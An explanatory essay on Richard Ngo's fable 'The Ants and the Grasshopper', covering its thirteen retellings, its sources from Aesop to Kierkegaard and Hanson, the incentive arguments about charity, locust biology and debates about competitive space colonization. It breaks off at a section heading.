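# Richard Ngo's "The Ants and the Grasshopper": a retold fable about charity, work and the far future

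## What is the story, and what did Ngo build it from?

*The Ants and the Grasshopper* (2023) is a short story by Richard Ngo, an artificial intelligence researcher and fiction writer. It retells Aesop's fable about a grasshopper who sings through the summer and has to beg the ants for food in winter. The story takes about five minutes to read and tells the encounter thirteen times. The first telling stays close to Aesop. By the last, the ants are machines spreading from star to star, and the grasshopper is a mind with very little left to trade.

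Ngo published the story on 4 June 2023 on Narrative Ark, his fiction site, and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning, decision theory and AI. Parables are an established genre there, and the forum's *Parables & Fables* topic page lists Ngo's story alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" and two pieces by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Ngo grew up in New Zealand and Vietnam. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he has moved back and forth between philosophy and machine learning since his student days. He worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, and then became an in-house futurist at OpenAI. According to Transformer's article *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he joined OpenAI in 2021, so he was working there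 when he posted the fable.

In *Stories*, the introduction to his online pieces, Ngo briefly explains that he writes fiction because it "forces concreteness" about both what the future contains and how people, or AIs, would experience it. He sorts his work into traditional short stories, "vignettes and fables", and what he calls AI autofiction, which describes the world from the point of view of future AIs. He uses the fables to explore ideas "more directly", and recommends starting with this one. He seems never to have stated its moral, so readers have to infer his intentions from the text and a handful of his comments under it.

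In December 2025 Ngo published *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*, a book of 22 stories, three of them new. He writes in *Stories* that the book contains revised versions of most of the pieces listed there, but doesn't say which. The list has 26 titles, so at least seven are missing from the book, and the fable may be one of them.

### The thirteen fragments

The retellings are fragments, some only a sentence long. Seven start the story again, six of them with the words "One winter". The other six open with an ellipsis and replace the earlier text from some point onward. In fragment 3, Ngo changes only the ants' mood as they walk away. In fragment 4, he changes the grasshopper's answer, which changes the plot. Fragment 6 opens with the last sentence of a speech, so the long history in fragment 5 becomes something the ants have been reciting to the grasshopper as their reason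 for refusing.

The numbers below follow the current text. Ngo has moved fragment 7 since he first posted the story.

| Fragment | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The grasshopper admits to singing and dancing all summer. The ants turn away in disgust. |
| 2 | The ants are sympathetic but refuse, since feeding it would set up the wrong incentives. |
| 3 | They refuse as before, with some pride at being too clever to help. |
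| 4 | The grasshopper did store food and lost it in a flash flood. The ants feed it, and requests pour in from others. |
| 5 | The ants set up a system to check claims. It grows until they regulate everything and produce no food. |
| 6 | The ants cite that danger as their reason for giving nothing. |
| 7 | The ants go back to work, except for one, who whispers an offer of food at dusk. |
| 8 | Turned away, the grasshopper joins others of its kind. They change into locusts and destroy the colony. |
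| 9 | The ants, who know about locusts, kill the grasshopper without a word. |
| 10 | The grasshopper explains that it went its own way in a world that now belongs to those who act in unison. |
| 11 | The last remnant of the humans who chose individual freedom asks for help from the winners of a race to the stars. The race is still on, and the winners refuse. |
| 12 | A "starhopper" approaches self-copying machines, in a text full of bracketed technical notes. The narrator breaks off: "No, that's not it." |
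| 13 | The grasshopper offers a trade and the ants accept. They use up its energy reserves and store its mind, to run again when their expansion is over. |

### Aesop's fable and its disputed moral

Greek and Roman collectors gathered several hundred fables under the name Aesop. Scholars cite the one about the ants and the grasshopper as Perry 373, after the classicist Ben Edwin Perry's index. The Greek version has a cicada, which translators further north often replaced with a grasshopper. In winter, while the ants are drying wet grain, the hungry cicada asks them for some. They ask why it gathered nothing in the summer, and it answers that it had no time because it was making music. The ants laugh and tell it that if it piped in summer, it can dance in winter.

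Ngo does not say which version of the fable he worked from, but his opening is very close to the one in *The Aesop for Children*, an American collection from 1919. There, too, a family of ants is "drying out the grain" when a "starving" grasshopper comes up to beg. The grasshopper explains that it had no time to "store up any food", and the ants shrug "in disgust", turn their backs and go on with their work. When Ngo first posted the story, his ants asked the grasshopper whether it did not "store up any food", the exact phrase from 1919; he has since dropped the "any". He probably worked from the 1919 version or one derived from it, either directly or from memory.

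Ngo's omissions matter more. He cuts the ants' taunt in the 1919 version ("now dance!") and the editors' closing moral about there being a time for work and a time for play. He keeps the dancing but moves it into the grasshopper's confession, where it also appears in an older English text of Aesop's *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, whose insect spent the summer "drinking, singing, and dancing". As a result, the ants in the first fragment give no reason for their refusal. They are disgusted, and they go back to work. Many of the later fragments supply the missing reasons, good and bad.

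Tellers of the fable have usually taken the ants' side. William Caxton printed the first English Aesop in 1484. In his version, the ant refuses to give the singer any wheat, and Caxton adds that whoever does not work will go cold and hungry when need comes. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2016), by the folklorist D. L. Ashliman, collects English versions from Caxton's to one from 1912. Its epigraph is the verse from Proverbs that sends the sluggard to the ant to learn wisdom.

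The same collection includes a much less flattering fable about ants, "An Ant Formerly a Man", from Roger L'Estrange's Aesop of 1692. It is also ancient (Perry 166). The first ant was a farmer who kept stealing his neighbours' crops. Zeus turned him into an insect as punishment, but his character didn't change, and he still goes about the fields collecting what other people have grown. A reader who knew both fables could reasonably wonder whether the ants in the grasshopper story had stolen the grain they were drying.

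The singer also had defenders. *Song and Sustenance*, an article on the fable's medieval relatives, quotes a bestiary (a book that draws lessons from animals) on the cricket, which becomes so absorbed in its song that it stops eating, lets itself be caught and dies singing. The bestiary's writer compares the cricket to the just man who forgets worldly things and dies praying. He concedes the ant's point that song feeds no one, but admires the cricket anyway. Jean-Jacques Rousseau criticized the ant in *Émile* (1762), arguing that children who learn the French version by heart will want to be the ant and will learn from it to mock the people they turn away.

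In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits made the grasshopper the hero outright. It would sooner die than work, and it refuses food from its disciples because they would have to work to provide it. Before it dies, it defends its way of life by arguing that prudent creatures labour now to be safe later, and that if they ever succeeded completely, there would be no more winters to prepare for and no further use for prudence. Suits asks what anyone would do then, and answers that they would play games, which he defines as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts rules against doing so because without them there would be no golf. On this account, play is what remains worth doing once the work is done, and the grasshopper was unlucky to live before then. Ngo does not credit Suits, and nothing in the story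 shows that he had read him. But he arrives at a similar question in fragment 13, which ends with the words "Waiting for summer" after the ants have put off everything they value until their expansion is over.

### The credited sources

Below the story, Ngo credits Aesop, Søren Kierkegaard, Robin Hanson, sadoeuphemist and Ben Hoffman as inspirations. He doesn't name specific works, and some are easier to identify than others. He also leaves out Orson Scott Card, though the whispering ant in fragment 7 quotes Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead*.

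The clearest source of the form is *frog scorpion* (2020) by sadoeuphemist, a writer on the blogging site Tumblr. It reworks another fable in the way Ngo reworks Aesop's. A scorpion asks a frog to carry it across a river and promises not to sting, since then both would drown. It stings anyway, because that is its nature. Seventeen variations follow. As in Ngo's story, some start again from the first sentence, while others open with an ellipsis and amend the previous variation.

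The early variations treat the crossing as a strategic problem. In one, the frog feels something stir on its back, panics and dives, drowning a scorpion that may have meant no harm. In the next, the scorpion holds its stinger to the frog's neck for the whole crossing, so that each can kill the other and neither does. Then the frog sees that it will lose this protection on reaching land, while the scorpion cannot lower its stinger over deep water, so they stop in the middle of the river. The later variations are more lyrical, and the animals talk about love and what lies on the far bank. Ngo's story also moves from incentives to a kind of elegy. His star-conquering ants may also echo the scorpion fable when they tell the grasshopper that helping would "go against our nature".

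Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher, is a less certain match. The likeliest source is the opening of *Fear and Trembling* (1843), his book on God's command that Abraham sacrifice his son Isaac. It begins with a man who has loved the story since childhood but understands it less as he gets older. Four short retellings follow, each starting in the early morning and differing from the Bible's account. In the first, Abraham pretends that killing Isaac is his own wish, so that the boy will lose faith in him rather than in God. In the second, he does all that God asks, sacrifices the ram in Isaac's place, and is never happy again. In the third, he rides out alone to beg forgiveness for having been willing to kill his son. In the fourth, Isaac sees his father's hand clench in despair and loses his faith.

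In the critical guide edited by Conway (2015), Jacob Howland reads these pages as midrash, the rabbinic practice of interpreting scripture by retelling it and filling in what it leaves out. This also fairly describes Ngo's method. Kierkegaard's narrator retells the story because no version makes Abraham intelligible to him, and the "No, that's not it" of fragment 12 sounds like the same dissatisfaction. The resemblance is strong, but it doesn't prove that Ngo drew on these pages. Kierkegaard wrote many other parables, and Ngo could have had one of those in mind.

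Ngo took ideas more than form from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The grasshopper of fragment 11 looks back on an age when "it was the dreamtime, and the world was young". Hanson used that word in a 2009 blog post, "This Is the Dream Time". He argued that the present is a brief and unusually rich period, when people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive, and that poorer descendants in a more competitive world will look back on it with wonder. The race to the stars in the same fragment resembles Hanson's economic model of space colonization, a paper that Ngo discussed with readers in the comments.

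Ben Hoffman's contribution is almost certainly *A War of Ants and Grasshoppers*, a short dialogue on his blog, Compass Rose. The unfortunate creature in it is an ant whose colony had stored food for the winter. At the end of autumn the colony went to war with another, lost, and had its larvae carried off. The ant's listener is sure that somebody must have planned this, and suggests that the grasshopper provoked the war to get at the abandoned stores. The ant says that the grasshopper was only hopping about, minding its own business. The listener then suggests that the victors live by plunder and that peaceful colonies are doomed. The ant replies that the victors lost many of their own and now have more food than they can use, so they would have been better off never noticing their neighbours. Foragers met by chance, and after that neither side could risk letting the other strike first. The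 listener still insists that someone must have gained. When the ant allows that some birds ate the bodies, the listener asks whether the birds did it.

Hoffman calls this a parable about the difference between motives and ecological niches, meaning that someone profiting from a disaster is poor evidence that anyone intended it. Ngo seems to have borrowed at least two pieces of it for his story, though he has not confirmed either. One is the fear of being struck first, which in fragment 9 gets the grasshopper killed before it can speak. The other is the beggar who did store food and lost it through no fault of its own. Ngo's ants face this case in fragment 4, but Aesop's never did.

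## Should the ants feed the grasshopper?

In fragment 1, the ants barely consider the question before they turn away in disgust. Disgust at idleness may be useful in a colony where everyone lives off everyone else's labour, but it doesn't help the ants predict what would happen if they shared some grain. The ants in fragment 2 would like to help, but they think they have to "conditionalize" their philanthropy, because if they feed creatures that put off their work, more creatures will do the same and there will be too little food to go round.

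### Refusing for the sake of incentives

Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when they expect others to cover their losses. Here is an example with invented figures, not Ngo's. Suppose storing food for the winter lowers a grasshopper's welfare by 20 points, counting both the effort and the lost singing, and starving lowers it by 100. If the grasshopper stores nothing and has a probability *p* of getting food from the ants, its expected loss is 100 × (1 − *p*) points. Storing is better when that loss is above 20, which means when *p* is below 80%. A grasshopper that expects help half the time has an expected loss of 50 if it stores nothing, so it works, but one that expects help nine times in ten has an expected loss of only 10, so it sings.

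The grasshopper makes this choice in summer, based on the help it expects. Refusing to feed it in winter can deter other grasshoppers, and feeding it can tempt them, only if they hear about it. The argument in fragment 2 is sound if they do, but Ngo doesn't mention this condition.

The threshold is also high. With these figures, the ants could feed three idle beggars in four, and every grasshopper that did the sum correctly would still store food. Real grasshoppers would differ, and one that found storing three times as hard, at a cost of 60, would give up once its chance of help passed 40%. The grasshopper in the story doesn't seem to have done any sum, since it says that it "lost track of time". The prospect of starving did not make it prepare for winter, so a stricter rule at the anthill probably wouldn't have either.

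The ants don't look into any of this, and Ngo hints at why. In fragment 2 they return to work with "a renewed sense of purpose". In fragment 3 this becomes "a flicker of pride" at being too clever to give help that would turn out badly in the long run. Their pride doesn't refute their argument. But accepting it makes them feel clever and lets them keep their grain, so they have little reason to check whether it applies to the grasshopper in front of them.

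### Open generosity and what it leads to

In fragment 4 the grasshopper did store food, but a flash flood washed it away. Here the ants' concern about incentives gives them a reason to help. Suppose that floods destroy one store in ten. Without help, a grasshopper that stores food loses 20 and also runs a 10% risk of starving, so its expected loss is 30. If the ants reliably feed flood victims, its expected loss falls to 20. Helping the unlucky therefore makes storing more attractive, provided the ants can tell who was unlucky.

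The ants can't feed the grasshopper without attracting others who want food. When they feed it "abundantly", it tells others how kind they were, and hundreds of creatures soon arrive with tragic stories of their own. If the ants feed anyone with a sad story, an idle grasshopper can expect help almost every time, at least until the grain runs out. The ants end up posting guards at their doors and regretting the first gift.

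Fragment 5 continues from there, and each step is a fairly sensible response to the last. Many of the claims are false but plenty are true, so the ants vet them. Fraudsters get better at passing, and the ants demand more proof. Other creatures can't manage the paperwork alone, so they move their food into large storehouses that can. Small private stores tend to fail one at a time, but when a large storehouse fails, all its depositors go hungry together. One year several fail, and the ants nearly starve making up the shortfall. To prevent a repeat, they tax and regulate the storehouses, then take charge of more and more of the ecosystem, until they are too busy governing to grow any food. Some of them become corrupt or tyrannical. The version Ngo posted in June 2023 said that these ants had begun "with the best of intentions", but he later cut the phrase, which leaves their original motives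 open.

This is believable as a warning about how institutions grow, but less convincing as a prediction, because the ants could have stopped at several points. For example, they could have tolerated some fraud. In the flood example, if the ants feed every real victim, storing remains the better choice as long as they catch more than one in five false claims. A real colony would have to do better than that, since every successful fraud uses up grain and Ngo's fraudsters keep improving. The ants could also have decided in advance how much to give away each winter and stopped when it was gone. Some deserving creatures would have gone hungry, though fewer than if the ants had given nothing.

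In fragment 6, the ants choose to give the grasshopper nothing, and they recite this whole history to it as their reason. They say they want to avoid centralization and limit their own power. That is a respectable worry, since whoever decides who eats has great power over everyone else. But it is an argument against running a vast system of relief, not against giving the grasshopper the meal it asked for. Ngo has the ants walk away pleased to have found "such legible and defensible reasons" for keeping all the food. "Legible" is the right word, because anyone could inspect and approve these reasons, whether or not they are what moved the ants.

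### The ant who whispers

In fragment 7, one ant whispers its offer of food and adds: "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation."

The line comes from a parable in Card's 1986 science fiction novel *Speaker for the Dead*. *Orson Scott Card and the parable of the woman caught in adultery* (Clifton, 2013) reproduces it in full, and Goodreads' *Speaker for the Dead Quotes* includes Card's attribution to "Letters to an Incipient Heretic" by San Angelo, a fictional saint. The parable builds on the Gospel story in which Jesus saves an adulteress from stoning by inviting anyone without sin to throw the first stone. Card adds two other rabbis who face the same mob. One talks the crowd out of it, leads the woman away, and whispers that she should tell the magistrate who saved his mistress. She lives because her city is too corrupt to defend itself against disorder. The other rabbi repeats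 Jesus's words, and the people drop their stones. Then he picks one up and kills her with it, saying that the law will die if only perfect people may enforce it. She dies because her city is too rigid. San Angelo concludes that most communities lurch between corruption and rigidity, and that only one rabbi ever expected people to keep the law and still forgive the deviation, "So of course, we killed him."

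Ngo's ants have been rigid up to this point, and fragments 4 and 5 describe how generosity might decay into corruption. The whispering ant is trying to find a balance between rigidity and corruption, and with the figures above, it could succeed. If one idle beggar in a hundred meets such an ant, idleness still carries an expected loss of 99, so every grasshopper that thinks ahead will store food. The rule survives because the gift is rare and kept secret. The gift in fragment 4 could not work this way, because its recipient told everyone. The whispered gift would also fail if every colony had a few kind ants and every grasshopper knew it.

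Card's parable complicates the story, whether or not Ngo intended it to. In the parable, the rabbi who whispers is the corrupt one, while the Jesus of the Gospel story stops the stoning in front of the crowd. The ant is better than Card's whisperer because it asks for no favour in return. But it gives away food that presumably belongs to the colony, without the colony's consent, and it helps whoever it happens to pass. Many secret exceptions like this would amount to a system of favouritism.

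Ngo was unsure where to put this fragment. He originally placed it after the ants' speech about centralization, then moved it up to follow the flicker of pride, where it appears in an audio feed's copy of the June 2023 text. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, noticed the change and asked about it in the comments. Ngo replied that forgiving a "deviation" makes sense only if the grasshopper is at fault, rather than merely unlucky. He also said that the early fragments are about individuals and the later ones about systems, so he preferred to go straight from "centralized government" to "locust war" without an individual act of kindness in between.

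Raemon wanted the fragment back, and said so again when voting for the story in the 2023 Review, LessWrong's delayed vote on which posts of that year had lasting value. To Raemon, the line in its original place had felt like the climax of a small arc, in which a person who knows the particular case can still decide to do something kind even when large systems have become grotesque, and perhaps even when they are also necessary. As for the missing deviation, Raemon was happy to imagine a grasshopper that had slacked off a bit, been a bit unlucky, and learned from it. Ngo eventually replied that he had thought about this "on and off for several years" and decided that Raemon was right, and he moved the fragment back.

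The later position does seem better. After fragment 3, "the law" could only mean a rule of thumb about lazy insects, but after fragments 5 and 6 it can mean a system of vetting and regulation, or the fear of building one. The whisper is also a reply to the ants' speech, since it shows they had a choice between governing everyone and feeding no one.

### Locusts

Until fragment 8, only the grasshopper suffers when the ants refuse. That fragment returns to the disgusted ants of fragment 1 and follows the grasshopper after they turn it away. It huddles with other grasshoppers against the cold, the serotonin in their starving brains passes "a critical threshold", and they turn into locusts and destroy the colony.

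The biology is partly right. Locusts are grasshopper species that can switch between a solitary form, which avoids other locusts, and a gregarious form, which seeks them out and gathers in swarms. *Epigenetic remodelling of brain, body and behaviour during phase change in locusts* (Burrows, Rogers and Ott, 2011) describes how this happens in the desert locust. After two to four hours in a crowd, a solitary locust behaves just like one whose ancestors have lived in crowds for generations. The sight and smell of other locusts together can cause the change, and so can repeated touches on the hind legs, which experimenters imitate with a small paintbrush. Serotonin rises sharply during those first hours, and drugs that block it prevent the change. Researchers also applied serotonin directly to the nervous systems of locusts that had never met another locust, and these locusts became gregarious.

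The rise occurs in the thoracic ganglia, though, clusters of nerve cells in the middle of the body, rather than in the brain. The insects' behaviour changes within hours, but their colour takes a lifetime to change, and their muscles and skeleton take several generations.

Crowding is the main trigger, so the huddling in fragment 8 matters more than the hunger. Hunger contributes indirectly, because when food becomes patchy, locusts that would rather avoid one another have to gather on what is left. Serdo and Németh (2026), in *A systematic review of locust phase polyphenism*, which covers 400 studies, add that a protein shortage encourages cannibalism, and that this lowers the density at which swarms form. According to *Synergistic olfactory processing for social plasticity in desert locusts*, a crowd's growing demand for food then drives it out of poor areas in search of more. Ngo's swarm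 does the same when it heads for the anthill.

Serotonin doesn't have this effect in every species. *Serotonin enhances solitariness in phase transition of the migratory locust* found that serotonin made migratory locusts more solitary. The researchers suggest that the results may differ partly because they treated the brain, while the desert locust experiments targeted the thoracic ganglia. Serdo and Németh also cite one desert locust study that found no evidence that serotonin affects whether the insects approach or avoid each other. They report that crowding stops desert locusts from learning new aversions but leaves their old ones intact, which makes the "half-remembered anger" that guides the story's swarm a little less fanciful.

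The possibility of locusts makes feeding the grasshopper a question of security rather than charity. If each refusal adds even slightly to the risk of a swarm, a meal may be a small sacrifice for greater safety, whether or not the grasshopper deserves it. But if the colony feeds creatures because they might attack, it is trading food for protection, which gives every beggar a reason to look dangerous.

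The ants in fragment 9 know about locusts and take another precaution. They kill the grasshopper and lose a dozen of their own in the fight. They no longer ask what it did in the summer, because its answer would make no difference. Like the warring colonies in Ben Hoffman's dialogue, they act out of fear rather than malice.

Given the research on locusts, the ants have less excuse than they think. A lone grasshopper is not a swarm, and Burrows and colleagues report that locusts crowded for a day lose their gregarious behaviour after four hours apart. Feeding this one and sending it off alone would probably have been safer than fighting it. But if word got out and hundreds came to the door, as in fragment 4, the ants would have gathered the crowd themselves.

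### Other ways to feed it

Several readers thought that the ants had better options than the ones Ngo gave them. One asked in the comments why the grasshopper couldn't trade labour for food. In the example above, the grasshopper loses 20 by storing food in summer. If it would lose 30 by working for the ants in winter, idleness would still be the worse choice, so death is a far heavier penalty than the incentives require. But the grasshopper arrives "starving and frail", so the ants would have to feed it first and trust it to work afterwards. They would also need to want its work. By fragment 13 the grasshopper does offer a trade, but it is offering to sell itself.

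Another commenter rewrote the fable at length. In this version the ants already produce one and a half times the food needed to feed everyone, and they throw the surplus away. When the grasshopper begins to explain how a flood ruined it, they say they don't need a story, because checking who deserves help is expensive and rewards people for staying needy. They give it food, a small home, medical care and schooling for its children, with no conditions. It has to earn luxuries by doing something others want. A few grasshoppers settle for the basics and never work, but most get restless or want the luxuries, and find jobs. One goes home with a team of ants to plant mangroves against the next flood.

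The commenter was arguing for a universal basic income, and the retelling removes a large part of Ngo's fragment 5, because if everyone gets food, nobody has to lie to obtain it and the ants have no claims to vet. But guaranteed help also leaves grasshoppers with no selfish reason to store food for survival, so everything depends on the ants' surplus. The commenter expected total production to fall, though not disastrously. On the retelling's figures, it could fall by a third before anyone went hungry, whereas Ngo's ants "cannot feed them all". The disagreement is largely about how much food there is and how many creatures would keep working, which can't be settled from either story.

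A third commenter had watched a clip in which the writer Sam Harris argues that nobody is truly self-made. The commenter was inclined to agree that people don't deserve their outcomes, but couldn't see how this justified forcing others to be generous. The commenter thought the hardest part of correcting for bad luck was making the system "strategy-proof", so that people do best by behaving as if it didn't exist. Insurance comes close, since it spreads risks that people don't want to bear alone, and the commenter wondered whether something similar could cover the risk of being born into bad circumstances. Such a scheme would need trustworthy records to show that a loss was not the victim's own fault. The commenter suggested storing these in many places to make them hard to forge, and admitted that the idea was far-fetched.

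Insurance could cover floods, at least. If one store in ten washes away each year, every grasshopper that stores food could leave a tenth of a winter's ration with the ants in the autumn, and that would feed the victims. An idle grasshopper would have contributed nothing, so it couldn't make a claim. The scheme would still be vulnerable to a flood that hit everyone at once, and insured grasshoppers might be careless about where they kept their food. But it could be useful without being perfectly strategy-proof, as long as storing food remained more attractive than singing.

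All these proposals treat the winter as nobody's fault. *A few more ants and grasshoppers*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, describes an "ant-made" winter that lasts thousands of years and was brought on by the ants' endless growth. This grasshopper did store food, but not enough to last that long. A commenter objected that this version, unlike Ngo's original, did not feel fair to the ants. It is slanted against them, but if the ants caused the winter, the grasshopper is asking for compensation. The argument about incentives then favors feeding it, because making the ants compensate the grasshopper would give them a reason not to cause another winter.

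## Can anything but expansion survive a race for the stars?

The grasshopper in fragment 10 went its own way and lost to ants with better supply chains; it was neither lazy nor unlucky. It tells them, "The age of heroes is over", and says the future belongs to those who can act "in flawless unison". The ants in fragment 9 acted this way when they killed a grasshopper by swarming it "as one". The new grasshopper asks for "magnanimity in victory", which winners can usually show without much loss once a contest is over, rather than pleading hardship or promising to do better.

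In fragment 11, the grasshopper is the last of the humans who chose individual freedom and spent their resources on "laughter and love" while others raced to claim the galaxies. It calls the winners ants because they gave up everything for a collective cause, but their faces "flicker with inscrutable geometric patterns". The ants have enormous stockpiles and won't share them, explaining that the contest isn't over and there are still galaxies to win. They admit that they don't know what the stockpiles are for, and Ngo gives them no answer.

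The race has an end because the universe's expansion is accelerating. A ship that leaves today can reach only a limited number of galaxies, even at close to the speed of light, and more become unreachable every year. The limit is the "cosmological event horizon" that the ants mention. Once the last unclaimed star has passed beyond it, the ants will have to find another use for what they have gathered. Ngo's timing is loose, though. The grasshopper says it lives in the "degenerate era", the astronomers' name for an age about a hundred trillion years away, and every distant galaxy will be out of reach long before then.

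The grasshopper concludes that the universe "can never, in the long term, reward other values" over efficient colonization. Robin Hanson's economic model of space colonization gives a reason to believe this.

### Why the fastest end up at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models stars as "oases" in nearly empty space. A seed lands at an oasis, builds a colony from local resources, and launches more seeds toward other oases. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they value and are free to act on it, that technology has stopped improving, and that whoever first reaches an oasis keeps it. Nobody can police the frontier, because colonists there already travel at the highest speed they can sustain. In a 1998 reply to Wei Dai, a mailing-list correspondent, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with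 their lead.

Colonists choose how long to stay at an oasis, how many seeds to send, how fast and far to send them, and how sturdy to make them. Suppose a colony has resources *R* for making seeds, each seed uses *C* of those resources, and one seed in *A* survives the journey. The colony then leaves *R* / (*C* × *A*) successors on average. A strategy can last at the frontier only if this number is at least one, and the fastest strategy that meets this condition will lead.

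At the very front, the number of surviving successors each colony leaves settles at exactly one. Suppose one seed in 500 survives, and a colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, leaving two successors. A rival that launches 500 seeds a little earlier leaves only one, but that one reaches the next oasis first. A faster rival has already put into speed whatever a colony could have spared for other purposes. Even if nobody wants this outcome, colonists who devote resources to laughter and love fall behind, and after enough generations none of them are left at the frontier. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* argues more generally that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others".

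The sacrifices can be extreme. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, making seeds twice as tough raises the odds to one in a million, because halving the danger throughout the journey takes the square root of the survival odds. A frontier colony would therefore give up a trillion ordinary seeds for a million tougher ones, and those for a thousand that are twice as tough again. It would also use everything it had to leave. Hanson's frontier colonists would therefore have no stores to refuse anyone, unlike Ngo's ants, who have "stockpiles of astronomical scale".

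Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, retells the model without the equations. He claims only that there is at least a 5% chance his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He adds that a strong and lasting central government could prevent such a race by keeping all colonists similar enough in character to expand slowly, if it acted before a varied group of them got too far away to control.

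In *This is the Dream Time*, the source of the grasshopper's word "dreamtime", Hanson explains why he expects our descendants to be poorer. People have grown richer only because output has grown faster than population. If incomes doubled every century, they would rise by a factor of 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. So growth in output must slow, while groups that have many children keep growing, until most people live close to subsistence. Hanson thinks they will be "basically happy" and will remember our time for its "consequential delusions", such as spending vast sums on medicine that doesn't make people healthier.

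Ngo's grasshopper has lived through the change, and it misses things that are harder to dismiss as delusions. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson says he let the subject of delusions distract him. He also says he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be, and Fragment 11 is largely about that pain.

### Lions, probes and a 1% handicap

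One reader on LessWrong doubted that competition is so strict. Living things have competed for billions of years, yet lions rest 80% of the time and birds perform elaborate courtship displays. The reader asked why von Neumann probes, machines that travel to other star systems and build copies of themselves, should be any different.

Another commenter replied that probes would face different selection pressures, because the fastest would win the race to claim unowned space, not the "most strategically lazy". The commenter cited Hanson's paper and recalled raising the problem that led to it. The commenter was probably Carl Feynman, whose remark Hanson credits as the inspiration. A third commenter explained the animals' behaviour by circumstances that probes wouldn't share: lions can't store much meat, so they gain little by hunting more than they need, and courtship exists because animals reproduce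 sexually.

Ngo partly agreed with both sides. He thought the lions were a poor example because engineers would optimize probes far harder than evolution has optimized animals. Much of animals' strange behaviour also comes from preying on and mating with one another, whereas probes would compete mostly by racing. But he called Hanson's argument only a "useful first approximation", because the reachable universe might be too small for slight inefficiencies to matter much. He also thought racing leaves room for simple kinds of altruism. A probe that dealt directly with rivals would need ways to tell when they were exploiting its kindness, but one that was only racing them could accept a "1% efficiency hit" from building workers that aren't conscious.

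Whether a probe could afford that 1% depends on how often it pays. Suppose two lineages start level, and in every round of settlement the kinder one founds 1% fewer colonies than it otherwise would. After 10 rounds it has about 90% of its rival's holdings, after 100 rounds 37%, and after 1,000 rounds 0.004%. (This is a simplification, because the number of colonies can't multiply freely once nearby stars are taken.)

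The number of rounds of selection depends on how far each probe travels. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, so selection has many generations to act on. Probes that flew straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few. Hanson rules out fast, reliable voyages of a million light-years in his 2008 chapter, but Ngo's ants travel in "million-lightyear slingshots". Crossing ten billion light-years would still take about 10,000 of these hops, and a 1% loss at each one would leave the kinder lineage with essentially nothing. Ngo's point is stronger for longer voyages or smaller handicaps.

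Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, argued in 2012 that the handicap could be very small. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing at about the same time: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the stars with happy lives, and the Locusts, who only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can race just as hard and wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies. Until then, they only have to carry the instructions. A probe already needs software, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes in all, so the extra instructions might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller gap than chance differences in the positions of stars would produce.

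In an endless universe, even this would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take everything beyond. In our universe, both sides run out of reachable galaxies before that happens. Shulman added that probes can check their stored goals against spare copies, so their values don't have to mutate the way genes do.

A reply to his post, apparently from Hanson, agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of what was left, but said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". The response was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. If Shulman is right, the grasshopper of fragment 11 was wrong about the universe, and could have had its laughter and love if it had saved nearly all of them for the end.

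### Rivals who only want to race

Shulman's argument relies on what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they use the winnings. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a race for the stars could go badly. In one, all the racers waste resources and would prefer to slow down. They can solve this by making and keeping an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilizations could often do so.

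In the other, harder case, a rival might value growth and consumption for their own sake. Carlsmith and Shulman call such rivals locusts, although in Ngo's story they are more like the ants of fragment 11, who "must expand, expand, expand", than the locusts of fragment 8. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even a machine that only wanted to make paperclips wouldn't do this willingly, because it would have nothing left to make them from. Other racers could therefore bargain with the machine, but not with locusts, because a bargain would require locusts to give up what they want.

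Good values may also rule out some of the best strategies. If the most competitive way to settle a planet involves suffering, a decent colonist will refuse it and may fall behind. Ngo's 1% for building unconscious workers is a handicap of this kind, and Shulman's instructions-only payload doesn't remove it.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require someone to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. This frightens him because it means controlling what other minds may become. In fragment 6, the ants gave their fear of such power as a reason to do nothing. That excuse is better at the scale of galaxies, but doing nothing is also more dangerous.

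One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them, so that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. But defending settled stars doesn't slow a race for unsettled ones. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, was wary of such confidence. He was also unsure that a world of locusts would be worthless, since they would have to be highly intelligent and might well be conscious.

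Ngo's ants don't fit neatly into either group. In fragment 11 they don't know what they are gathering resources for, but by fragment 13 they have values that "all the eons of striving were ultimately for". They have become more like Shulman's Eudaimonians, and a grasshopper can make deals with them.

### From begging to trading

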